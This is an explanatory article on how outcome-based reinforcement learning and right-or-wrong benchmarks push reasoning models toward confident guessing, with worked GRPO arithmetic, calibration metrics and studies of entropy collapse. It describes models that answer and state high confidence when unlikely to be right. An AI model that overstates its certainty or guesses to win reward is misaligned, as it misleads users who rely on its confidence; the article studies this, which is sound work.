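# How outcome-based reinforcement learning affects overconfidence in reasoning models and agents

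## Confidence, calibration and reinforcement learning on checked answers

A language model is overconfident when the confidence it expresses exceeds, on average, the share of its answers that are right. For example, a user might ask a model how many positive whole numbers divide 360, and how sure it is. The model correctly factors 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5, but when it multiplies 4 × 3 × 2 to get the number of divisors, it drops the last factor and answers 12 instead of 24, with 95% confidence. This one error doesn't show that the model is overconfident, because a model whose 95% answers are right 95% of the time still gets one in twenty wrong. But if 40 out of 100 answers given with 95% confidence are wrong, that figure misleads anyone who uses it to decide which answers to check.

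Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and agents also take actions, such as running code or searching the web. Developers train both largely by outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards an attempt only for its final result, such as a correct number or a program that passes its tests. Testing whether this training makes models overconfident requires a model from before the training, the same model from after it, and a way to measure confidence in both, all of which are harder to get than they seem.

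### The stages of training

Training begins with a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

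Instruction tuning, which papers usually call supervised fine-tuning or SFT, trains the base model on example requests paired with good responses. For a reasoning model, the examples include long written-out reasoning.

Preference fine-tuning usually comes next, and it uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, on judgments of which response is better. They then train the language model to get high scores. With direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a reward model. The judgments don't have to come from people. For their reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues paired each response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and labelled the larger model's response as better.

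Outcome-based reinforcement learning is often the last stage of training. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier open model, named it "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). The method keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function.

Not all developers follow this order. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes what models report, lists the checkpoints (saved copies of a model) that three open projects released. OLMo 2 was trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Apertus 1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning before DPO, and a further alignment stage came last. The recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, starts with SFT on a small set of example conversations, followed by reinforcement learning, another round of SFT, and a second round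 of reinforcement learning. That last round took 1,700 steps and used preference-based rewards only in the final 400.

A released reasoning model has therefore usually been through several kinds of training, any of which could have changed its confidence. Comparing it with an ordinary chat model cannot show which kind caused a difference. Researchers can better isolate the effect of reinforcement learning by testing checkpoints from just before and just after that stage, or by testing models that skipped the middle stages. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the RL-Zero line of Olmo 3, for example, ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model.

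### One training step

When the divisor question is used as a training example, the model writes several attempts, choosing each token with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A checker then extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with the reference answer, 24. The mathematics checker for Olmo 3 tidies the formatting, uses a symbolic algebra library to compare the answers, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the checker runs a set of tests. Ettinger and colleagues tried setting the reward to the percentage of tests passed, and also tried giving a reward of 1 only when every test passed.

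This checker scores only the final answer. An attempt that reaches 24 through two errors that cancel gets a reward of 1, while an attempt that ends in 12 or "I don't know" gets 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, write the reward as an indicator function with only these two values and no term for confidence.

Real training runs often depart a little from this binary reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also received an equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's reasoning model also included open-ended chat, where another language model gave scores anywhere between 0 and 1.

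The next job is to turn rewards into changes in the model. The most common algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each attempt only with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes sixteen attempts and four of them end in 24, the right answer. The group's mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, whether it is part of a correct line of algebra, a superfluous remark, a "let me double-check" or an "I am certain".

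Each step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training covered 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. Two devices keep a single step from changing the model too much. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and a penalty (the KL term) discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Ettinger and colleagues kept the clipping but dropped the penalty, a choice they describe as common practice.

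If all sixteen attempts are right, or all are wrong, no attempt did better than the group average and the model learns nothing from the question. Ettinger and colleagues filter such groups out. When nearly all attempts share a result, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it greatly enlarges the advantages, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A single right attempt among sixteen gets +3.87, more than twice what each right attempt would get if four were right. Olmo 3's version of the algorithm leaves out this division, called group normalization, so the four right attempts above would get +0.75 and the twelve wrong ones −0.25. Two papers that both report training "with GRPO" may therefore have calculated advantages differently.

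### Three readings of confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three ways, and a claim that training raised confidence means little unless it is clear which measure it refers to.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes, and the probabilities of the tokens it wrote can be combined into one number. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, multiply the probabilities along the sequence, while Damani and colleagues average them over the tokens of the final answer. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.65 and the average is 0.87. Neither number is exactly the probability that the answer is right. For example, a model can split its probability between "24" and "twenty-four", so each wording gets a fairly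 low probability even though both are the same answer.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes one way around the wording problem. The researchers have the model propose an answer, then ask it whether that answer is true. They use the probability it assigns to "True" as its confidence and call this P(True). Another way is to sample many answers and count how many agree. This works without access to the model's internal probabilities, but it requires many runs for each question.

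Stated confidence, also called verbalized confidence, is the number or phrase that the model writes, such as the 95% in the opening case. It is the only one of the three readings that an ordinary user sees as a figure. It is also generated text with its own token probabilities, so a model could write "60%" after an answer to which it gave a token probability of 0.99. In many experiments, researchers ask for a percentage only at test time. Damani and colleagues, for example, train their RLVR model to produce reasoning and an answer, and ask it for a confidence figure only when they evaluate it. The reward during training did not depend on that figure, so any change in it is a side effect.

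The last way to measure a model's confidence is by its behaviour, meaning whether it answers, hedges, abstains or runs a check first. A model is behaviourally calibrated when these choices match its chance of being right, which can only be judged by deciding how bad an error is. If a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50% and abstain when it is below. Its choice then shows only whether it acted as if that chance were above or below 50%. For agents, behaviour is often the only available measure, because they may take dozens of actions before anyone sees a result and nobody asks them for a percentage along the way.

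### Measuring the match: ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Calibration can be measured by counting once each answer has a confidence figure and has been marked right or wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration, in which 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The table below sorts ten answers from one model, invented for illustration, by the confidence it stated. The 12 from the opening case is the wrong answer in the top row.

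| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 20 points |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 25 points |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For the table, ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.18. Real data seldom fall into such neat groups, so researchers divide the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, commonly ten, and treat the answers in each interval as a group. Because the formula uses absolute values, ECE counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence. The simplest way to check which one a model shows on average is to subtract its accuracy from its average confidence. Here that is 78% − 60%, or 18 points of overconfidence.

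**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A right answer at 95% contributes 0.05², or 0.0025, and the wrong one at 95% contributes 0.95², or 0.9025. The ten squared differences add up to 2.66, for a Brier score of 0.266, and the single wrong answer at 95% accounts for about a third of the total. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected score is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

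**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 11 pairs, the wrong answer has higher confidence in 5, and 8 are ties, so AUROC is (11 + 4) / 24 = 0.625, somewhat better than the 0.5 expected by chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so if the model had said 99%, 98% and 97% instead of 95%, 75% and 50%, AUROC would still be 0.625, but ECE would rise to 0.38.

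Each measure can look good for a poor reason. The next table sets the ten answers beside three simpler cases.

| Confidence on the ten answers | Right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 75% or 50%, as above | 6 | 0.18 | 0.266 | 0.625 |
| 60% on every answer | 6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 100% on every answer | 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 100% on every answer, higher accuracy | 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

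A model whose confidence is always 60% and who gets six in ten answers right is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence can't help identify the four wrong answers. Its Brier score is still better than that of the original model, which had some ability to rank its answers. Its perfect ECE also depends on the difficulty of the questions. On a test where the same model gets three in ten right, its ECE would be 0.30. Damani and colleagues warn of the reverse case, in which uniformly high confidence looks well calibrated because the test set is easy.

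The two bottom rows matter most for reinforcement learning, which usually raises accuracy on the kind of task it trains. Confidence is 100% in both rows, and ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.10 only because the model makes fewer mistakes. Ma and colleagues note that ECE can drop trivially in this way during training, and they add a measure called positive calibration error, which counts only groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy. This excludes underconfident groups, but it would not help here because every answer is in one overconfident group, so the new measure also falls from 0.40 to 0.10. Average confidence on wrong answers stays at 100%, so a user who meets the one remaining error gets no more warning of it than before.

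## Why a right-or-wrong reward makes guessing pay

Suppose a model has only a 25% chance of getting the divisor question right. It can write its best guess anyway, or it can write "I don't know". The checker returns 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else, so for any chance p of being right:

expected reward for answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected reward for abstaining = 0

A wrong answer gets no less reward than an abstention, so answering has the higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right, p, is above 0. This holds even when the model has to guess a stranger's birthday from 365 possible dates.

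The same arithmetic applies to a training step. If the earlier group of sixteen attempts had four right answers, four that ended in "I don't know" and eight wrong numbers, the advantages would still be +1.73 for a right attempt and −0.58 for any other, so abstaining would be penalized as much as a wrong answer. But the twelve attempts that gave a number, a third of which were right, would have an average advantage of +0.19. The update would therefore make answering more likely and abstaining less likely.

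A right-or-wrong reward directly discourages abstention only on questions the model sometimes gets right, since the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Abstaining is most useful on questions the model never gets right, but there it can become less common only if the model carries over what it learned from questions where guessing sometimes succeeded. The model must also already abstain sometimes, because otherwise there are no abstentions for the reward to discourage, and the reward won't teach the model to start abstaining.

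### The same scoring in benchmarks

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that right-or-wrong grading on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, rewards guessing. They compare models to students who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones because a blank earns nothing. In their formal version, abstaining is never a model's best response, whatever the model believes about which answer the grader will accept. An abstention always scores 0, while at least one possible answer has some chance of scoring 1.

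"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews how ten influential benchmarks treat uncertainty. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, where a model's software repair must pass a set of tests. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives a response that doesn't help the user a 3 or 4, and a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a fluent answer that contains false statements.

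Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40. The other guesses and gets 4 of them right, so it ranks higher on accuracy, 64 to 60, despite giving 36 wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report a real case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and had an error rate above three quarters, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. When both models were told to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate.

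Benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong reward guessing by the same arithmetic as outcome-based reinforcement learning. Benchmark scores affect which models, training data and algorithms developers keep, while reinforcement learning uses right-or-wrong scores to update the model's weights at every training step. Either route could produce models that guess, even without the other. Neither the proof nor the survey of benchmarks measures how much guessing comes from each.

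### A penalty for wrong answers

Guessing stops being free once wrong answers cost something. Kalai and colleagues propose that a right answer should earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0 points, and a wrong answer minus t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. Answering then beats abstaining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying both sides by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and the pt terms cancel to leave p > t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but that penalty gives a threshold of two thirds.) The table shows the expected score for answering.

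| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Giving t points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer sets the same threshold, because it only shifts and rescales the rewards. GRPO with group normalization cancels both changes, so the two versions produce identical advantages.

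Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold with each question, and that established benchmarks such as SWE-bench should adopt this scoring, instead of another test built for hallucinations. No single level of caution is best for every penalty, so a model needs the penalty stated to adjust its caution to it. One model can then do best at every threshold by answering exactly when p is above t. Testers can check this behavioural calibration by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds.

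In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four frontier reasoning models with SimpleQA. They first asked the questions without mentioning the scoring, then asked them again with the scoring written into the prompt. The next table gives the average score per question.

| Model | No penalty, not told | No penalty, told | Penalty 1, not told | Penalty 1, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
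| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

All four models did better when the prompt stated the penalty, so they could hold back at least some bad guesses when given a reason to. But they still guessed far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative average scores even with the scoring stated in the prompt, and each would have done better by never answering. This behaviour is overconfident, but the experiment doesn't show where the overconfidence came from because it used only finished models and no earlier checkpoints.

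Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With plain questions, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised its score with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers from 0.43 to 0.52. Accuracy also fell and the penalized score rose for the other three models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

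Right-or-wrong scoring doesn't settle how a finished model behaves. When the models weren't told about scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about 33% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on about 1%. These shares can be worked out from the table because, with a penalty of 1, the score is right answers minus wrong ones. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to always guess raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, presumably because some of the answers it had been withholding were right. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* likewise reports that two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, declined to answer more often than the ordinary chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Other stages of training may well encourage abstention. The arithmetic shows that right-or-wrong scoring favors guessing, but not how strong that incentive is among the other pressures on a model.

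Making models more accurate won't eliminate the problem, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog post about the 2025 paper, because some questions have no available answer, however capable the model is. This seems right to me, though a model that is wrong on 2% of questions is less of a problem than one that is wrong on 40%.

Kalai and colleagues concede that, in practice, users rarely include a confidence threshold in their questions. A model that abstains well when the prompt states a penalty may therefore still guess in ordinary use.

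### Scores that make honesty the best policy

The choice between answering and abstaining, discussed so far, is separate from the confidence a model states, though papers often conflate the two. For example, Damani and colleagues point out that a binary reward treats a lucky guess like a confident right answer and an abstention like a wrong answer, and they conclude that it "incentivizes overconfident guessing". The reward does encourage guessing, but it doesn't follow that the model will be overconfident in the sense of stating too high a number.

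The theory of scoring rules makes this precise. Let q be the confidence that the model states. A scoring rule assigns one score, S(q, 1), if the answer is right and another, S(q, 0), if it is wrong. If higher scores are better, the model's expected score is

p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0)

A scoring rule is **proper** if stating the truth, q = p, gives an expected score at least as high as stating any other number. It is **strictly proper** if the truth gives a higher expected score than any other number. If a rule is proper but not strictly proper, an exaggerated number can earn the same expected score as the truth.

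The Brier score is strictly proper. With its sign flipped so that higher is better, its expected value is −(q − p)² − p(1 − p), where q is the model's stated confidence and p is its true chance of being correct. The second term doesn't depend on q, so misstating its confidence lowers the model's expected score by exactly (q − p)². If its true chance is 60% and it states 95%, it loses 0.35², or about 0.12.

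We can treat the binary reward as a score for the stated number, q. The reward doesn't change with q, so the expected score is always p, and the truth earns the same as an exaggeration. The reward therefore meets Damani and colleagues' definition of "proper", which allows ties, but it isn't strictly proper. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) accurately calls the reward "indifferent to the model's confidence".

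A linear score, which gives +q for a right answer and −q for a wrong one, is an example of a reward that does push stated confidence up. It penalizes confident errors more than hesitant ones, but the expected score is pq − (1 − p)q, or q(2p − 1), which rises with q when p is above 50%. The best confidence to state is then 100%. When p is below 50%, the best is 0%. The table compares the three scores for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

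| Stated confidence | Binary reward | Linear score | Brier score, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.04 | −0.40 |
| 60% (the truth) | 0.60 | 0.12 | −0.24 |
| 95% | 0.60 | 0.19 | −0.36 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.40 |

Confidence thresholds are closely related to strictly proper scores. Suppose a model states confidence q in an answer that has probability p of being correct, and a tester then draws a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If q is above t, the model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Otherwise it gets t points for abstaining. Averaged over all thresholds, the expected score is pq + (1 − q²)/2, which is highest at q = p. Averaging gives the model a reason to state p exactly, whereas a single fixed threshold gives the same expected score to every q on the same side of t. Apart from a constant and a factor of one half, this average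 equals the expected value of correctness minus the Brier score, the reward that Damani and colleagues use in place of the binary one.

### What indifference leaves open

Even when the reward doesn't depend on a model's stated confidence, that confidence can change by chance during training. Suppose that after answering 24, a model states 60% confidence in half of its attempts and 95% in the other half. All of these attempts get the same advantage because the checker grades only the answer. One batch may happen to contain more 95%s and the next more 60%s, so the proportions can drift, but on average the reward doesn't shift them in either direction.

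This argument applies to a confidence number that the model states after its answer. A phrase like "I am certain" in the middle of the reasoning can change what the model writes next, and therefore whether the answer is right. The same weights also produce both the answer and the number, so an update that makes right answers more likely can shift the number as a side effect. The binary reward directly explains why a model would stop abstaining. If its stated confidence also rises, something else must be responsible, such as the training algorithm or a habit the model already had.

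A model that stops abstaining can also become overconfident without stating higher confidence than before. For example, a model might answer 60 out of 100 questions, always at 80% confidence, and get 48 right. It abstains on the other 40, where it would have only a 20% chance of being right. After training, it answers all 100 and gets 56 right. If it states 20% confidence on the new answers, it is still perfectly calibrated. If it states 80% on them, its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 24 points.

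The reward does, however, push token probabilities towards overconfidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who might have appendicitis or a kidney stone. Suppose 60% of such patients have appendicitis, 30% have a kidney stone and 10% have something else. A model that gives the three diagnoses in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, of the time. A model that always answers "appendicitis" is right 60% of the time and earns more reward. Training for reward therefore favours giving "appendicitis" a probability close to 1, even though the diagnosis is wrong for four patients in ten. Repeated samples would also agree with each other, so both token probabilities and agreement between samples would overstate the model's accuracy.

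Puri and colleagues trained one model to give a single diagnosis and then sampled three answers from it for each case. The answers had a diversity score of 0.62, where 1 means all the answers differ. When they asked the same model to list several diagnoses in one response, the score rose to 0.99, so the model could still produce the alternatives. The comparison doesn't measure how varied the model's single answers were before training, so it can't show how much of the narrowing the reward caused.

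### Hedged answers

A model can express doubt and still give an answer, and the reward for a hedged answer depends on the checker. If the checker extracts only the number from "It's probably 24" and compares it with the reference, the word "probably" doesn't affect the reward. Neither does a stated percentage, so the reward gives the model no reason to hedge more when it is more likely to be wrong.

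Other checkers give no reward for a correct answer if it includes a hedge. When Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the model had to put its answer between two tags, and the answer had to match the reference exactly. If the reference is "Paris", then "probably Paris" between the tags earns 0. A model with a 60% chance of being right would therefore reduce its expected reward from 0.6 to 0 by adding "probably". Putting the same word in the reasoning before the tags would not affect the reward, so this kind of training could remove hedges from the answer users read while leaving them in reasoning they may skip.

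Vague answers also score poorly. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right that someone's birthday is in autumn, but only about a 1% chance on any particular date. If the checker accepts only an exact date, "sometime in autumn" gets a reward of 0, while "September 30" has an expected reward of 0.01. The reward therefore favors guessing a date, even though the vague answer is far more likely to be true and more useful to most people.

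A language model grader could help because it can recognize a hedge or a partly right answer, but Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept wrong answers, particularly long ones. If a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, even a guess with no chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" still gets 0.

Confidence thresholds don't fully solve this problem either. Kalai and colleagues say that a model facing a 75% threshold should give the most useful response in which it is at least 75% confident, which for the birthday question would be "sometime in autumn". But their scoring has only three outcomes (right, wrong and abstained), so someone still has to decide which one applies to that answer.

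## How the training algorithm pushes confidence up

Some measures of confidence rise when models train on a right-or-wrong reward, even though that reward doesn't depend on the confidence they state. This may be because of how training turns rewards into updates. Repeated updates can concentrate probability on a few responses, and GRPO's group normalization can distort a reward that would otherwise favor accurate probabilities. Reasoning before answering can also raise confidence, because once a model has written an argument for an answer, it is almost certain to give that answer.

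### A measured rise in confidence

Ma and colleagues tracked the confidence of an open model, Qwen3-8B, as they trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems for about 120 steps, with its long "thinking" mode switched off. They tested it on AIME24, a set of problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, and sampled eight answers to each problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so by the end the model had nearly the same high confidence in everything it wrote.

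They also report that positive calibration error, their measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper's text gives these as AIME24 results, but its main table lists them as averages over five mathematics tests, with confidence measured from token probabilities. On AIME24 alone, the error rose from 0.431 to 0.505. For stated confidence, the five-test average fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

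Under the paper's formula, positive calibration error can't exceed ECE, because it sums only some of ECE's terms. But the table gives an ECE of 0.248 after training, which is below the positive calibration error of 0.362. Perhaps Ma and colleagues averaged over only the overconfident groups. The 0.362 would then measure the size of the gap in those groups, but not how many answers they contain.

Ma and colleagues also don't specify which measure of confidence the training curve shows, and neither measure in their table fits. ECE is always at least as large as the difference between average confidence and accuracy. After training, token-probability confidence on AIME24 had an ECE of 0.370 with an accuracy of 42.5%, so it averaged at most about 0.80. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.515 with an accuracy of 40%, so it averaged at most about 0.92. Neither could have averaged 0.98, so the curve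 must come from a different calculation or a different test set-up. It shows that some measure of confidence rose, but not that the percentage a user reads went from 88% to 98%.

### Many policies are optimal

Ma and colleagues explain the rise with their Proposition 4.1. They claim that, unless the objective also rewards variety, any policy with the highest possible accuracy on a question must give all its probability to a single correct trajectory (a complete response, including the reasoning).

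This is wrong as stated, because a model can maximize its accuracy without always writing the same response. For example, it could find the number of divisors of 360 by factoring, or by listing all 24 divisors and counting them. If it never makes a mistake, its accuracy is 100% whether it always factors or uses each method half the time. The proof considers only policies under which the model always writes the same response. One of these policies is always optimal, but so is every mixture of correct responses, as stated in the paper's appendix.

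Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that every policy that writes only correct responses earns the maximum reward, whether it repeats one response or spreads its probability evenly over all of them. Once a model writes only correct responses, moving from one such policy to another doesn't change its reward, so any collapse onto a single response must come from the training process.

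A model that always factors 360 correctly and answers that it has 24 divisors isn't overconfident on that question, even if it gives the same response every time. It is overconfident if it is just as certain on a question it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that this will happen, because a small change in a question barely changes the model's probabilities but can completely change the right answer. For example, the model may write an equally fluent and certain solution for 396 that contains a wrong exponent. This seems plausible, but the proposition doesn't prove it, and only experiments can measure how far certainty carries over to other questions.

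The reward does favor a single answer when the model can't tell which answer is right, as in the earlier example of appendicitis and kidney stones. But the model could still reach that answer by many different trajectories.

### Why probability concentrates anyway

Suppose a model solves the divisor question by factoring in 50% of its attempts and by listing divisors in 10%, and fails in the other 40%. A group of sixteen attempts will contain about eight successes by factoring and one or two by listing. GRPO gives every success the same advantage, so factoring gets about five times as much total reinforcement. Lochab and colleagues calculate the effect on the ratio between the probabilities of two correct methods, π₁ and π₂:

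expected change in log(π₁/π₂) = η × A⁺ × K × (π₁ − π₂)

Here η is the learning rate, A⁺ is the advantage of a correct attempt and K is the number of attempts. The more common method's lead over the other grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger. Eventually the rare method may hardly appear. At a probability of 1%, it appears in only about 15% of groups of sixteen attempts, and in the rest only the common method is reinforced.

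The probabilities of two methods can also diverge when they start out equal, because one method will happen to appear more often in some batch. Lochab and colleagues tested this in a toy model with three correct outputs, where they could observe every probability exactly. GRPO concentrated probability on the correct output that was most likely at the start, or on an arbitrary one when all outputs started out equally likely. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for a simple learner that chooses among several equally good options. Without a penalty for drifting from its starting point, the learner ends up always choosing the same one.

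These calculations give each solution its own adjustable score. In a language model, all solutions share the same weights, so reinforcing one may also raise or lower the probability of another. The calculations therefore show why concentration is likely, but not how fast it will happen in a real model.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) had already found a related effect in machine translation. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* studies REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that raises the probability of each sampled token in proportion to its reward. In one simulation, they gave every token a reward of 1, so there was nothing to learn. They applied one update to each of 10,000 starting distributions taken from a translation model, and the distributions still became more concentrated on average, which they call the peakiness effect. This happens because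 samples mostly contain tokens that are already likely, so most updates make likely tokens even likelier.

They also trained a full German-to-English translation system with a reward based on BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. BLEU rose only slightly, from 30.31 to 30.73, while the output distributions became clearly more concentrated. They suspected that much of the improvement reported for reinforcement learning in translation came from this concentration and had little to do with the reward. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) tested this by making the distributions more or less concentrated. Training generally increased concentration, but improvements in BLEU didn't depend on it, so concentration looks like a side effect of training that doesn't explain the gains.

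The constant-reward result doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same reward, but random rewards do produce updates. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that when a small Qwen model was trained on random rewards, its probabilities became more or less concentrated depending on the clipping settings. An algorithm can therefore make a model more certain even when the reward contains no information about which answers are right.

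### Entropy collapse

Researchers usually track this concentration through entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens each have a 50% probability. A steep fall in entropy during training is called entropy collapse, which Puri and colleagues describe as a commonly documented failure of reinforcement learning with binary rewards. Choshen and colleagues had already measured a fall from 3.45 to 2.82 in their translation system.

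*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists several proposed causes of falling entropy. One, from Cui and colleagues, is that high advantages tend to go to tokens that are already likely. With only two possible tokens, raising the likelier one from 90% to 95% lowers entropy from 0.33 to 0.20, while raising the rarer one from 5% to 10% increases entropy by the same amount. Entropy therefore falls if training mostly raises the probability of tokens that are already likely.

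Clipping can also push confidence up, because it limits increases for unlikely tokens but not for the likeliest ones. With the usual setting of 0.2, it removes the training signal for raising a token's probability above 1.2 times its old value in one batch. A token at 1% therefore gets no further push past 1.2%, while a token at 90% can keep rising toward 100% because its limit would be 108%.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with different clipping limits. When they raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy increased instead of collapsing. With the usual limit, making more updates from each batch sped up the collapse. Training on less varied problems generally made the collapse worse.

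Jin and colleagues then looked at calibration and found that, before GRPO training, the model gave higher token probabilities to correct responses than to incorrect ones. After training, both probabilities were higher and the gap between them was smaller. They also changed entropy directly by adding a term for it to the training objective. Penalizing entropy strengthened both effects, while rewarding it weakened them, with larger rewards weakening them more.

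Because the researchers intervened on entropy, their result is stronger evidence than a correlation. But part of it is true almost by definition. The expected log probability of a token sampled from the model is the negative of the entropy, so lower entropy means higher token probabilities. The smaller gap is also hard to interpret. If all log probabilities move towards 0, their maximum, the difference between two averages will tend to shrink even if the model still ranks its answers equally well. AUROC would be a better test because it depends only on ranking. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, AUROC for token-probability confidence fell from 0.796 to 0.749, so that model lost some ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

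*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that average entropy can fall because a model has stopped making certain errors, stopped using redundant wording, or lost valuable ways of solving a problem. Only some of these changes would make the model overconfident.

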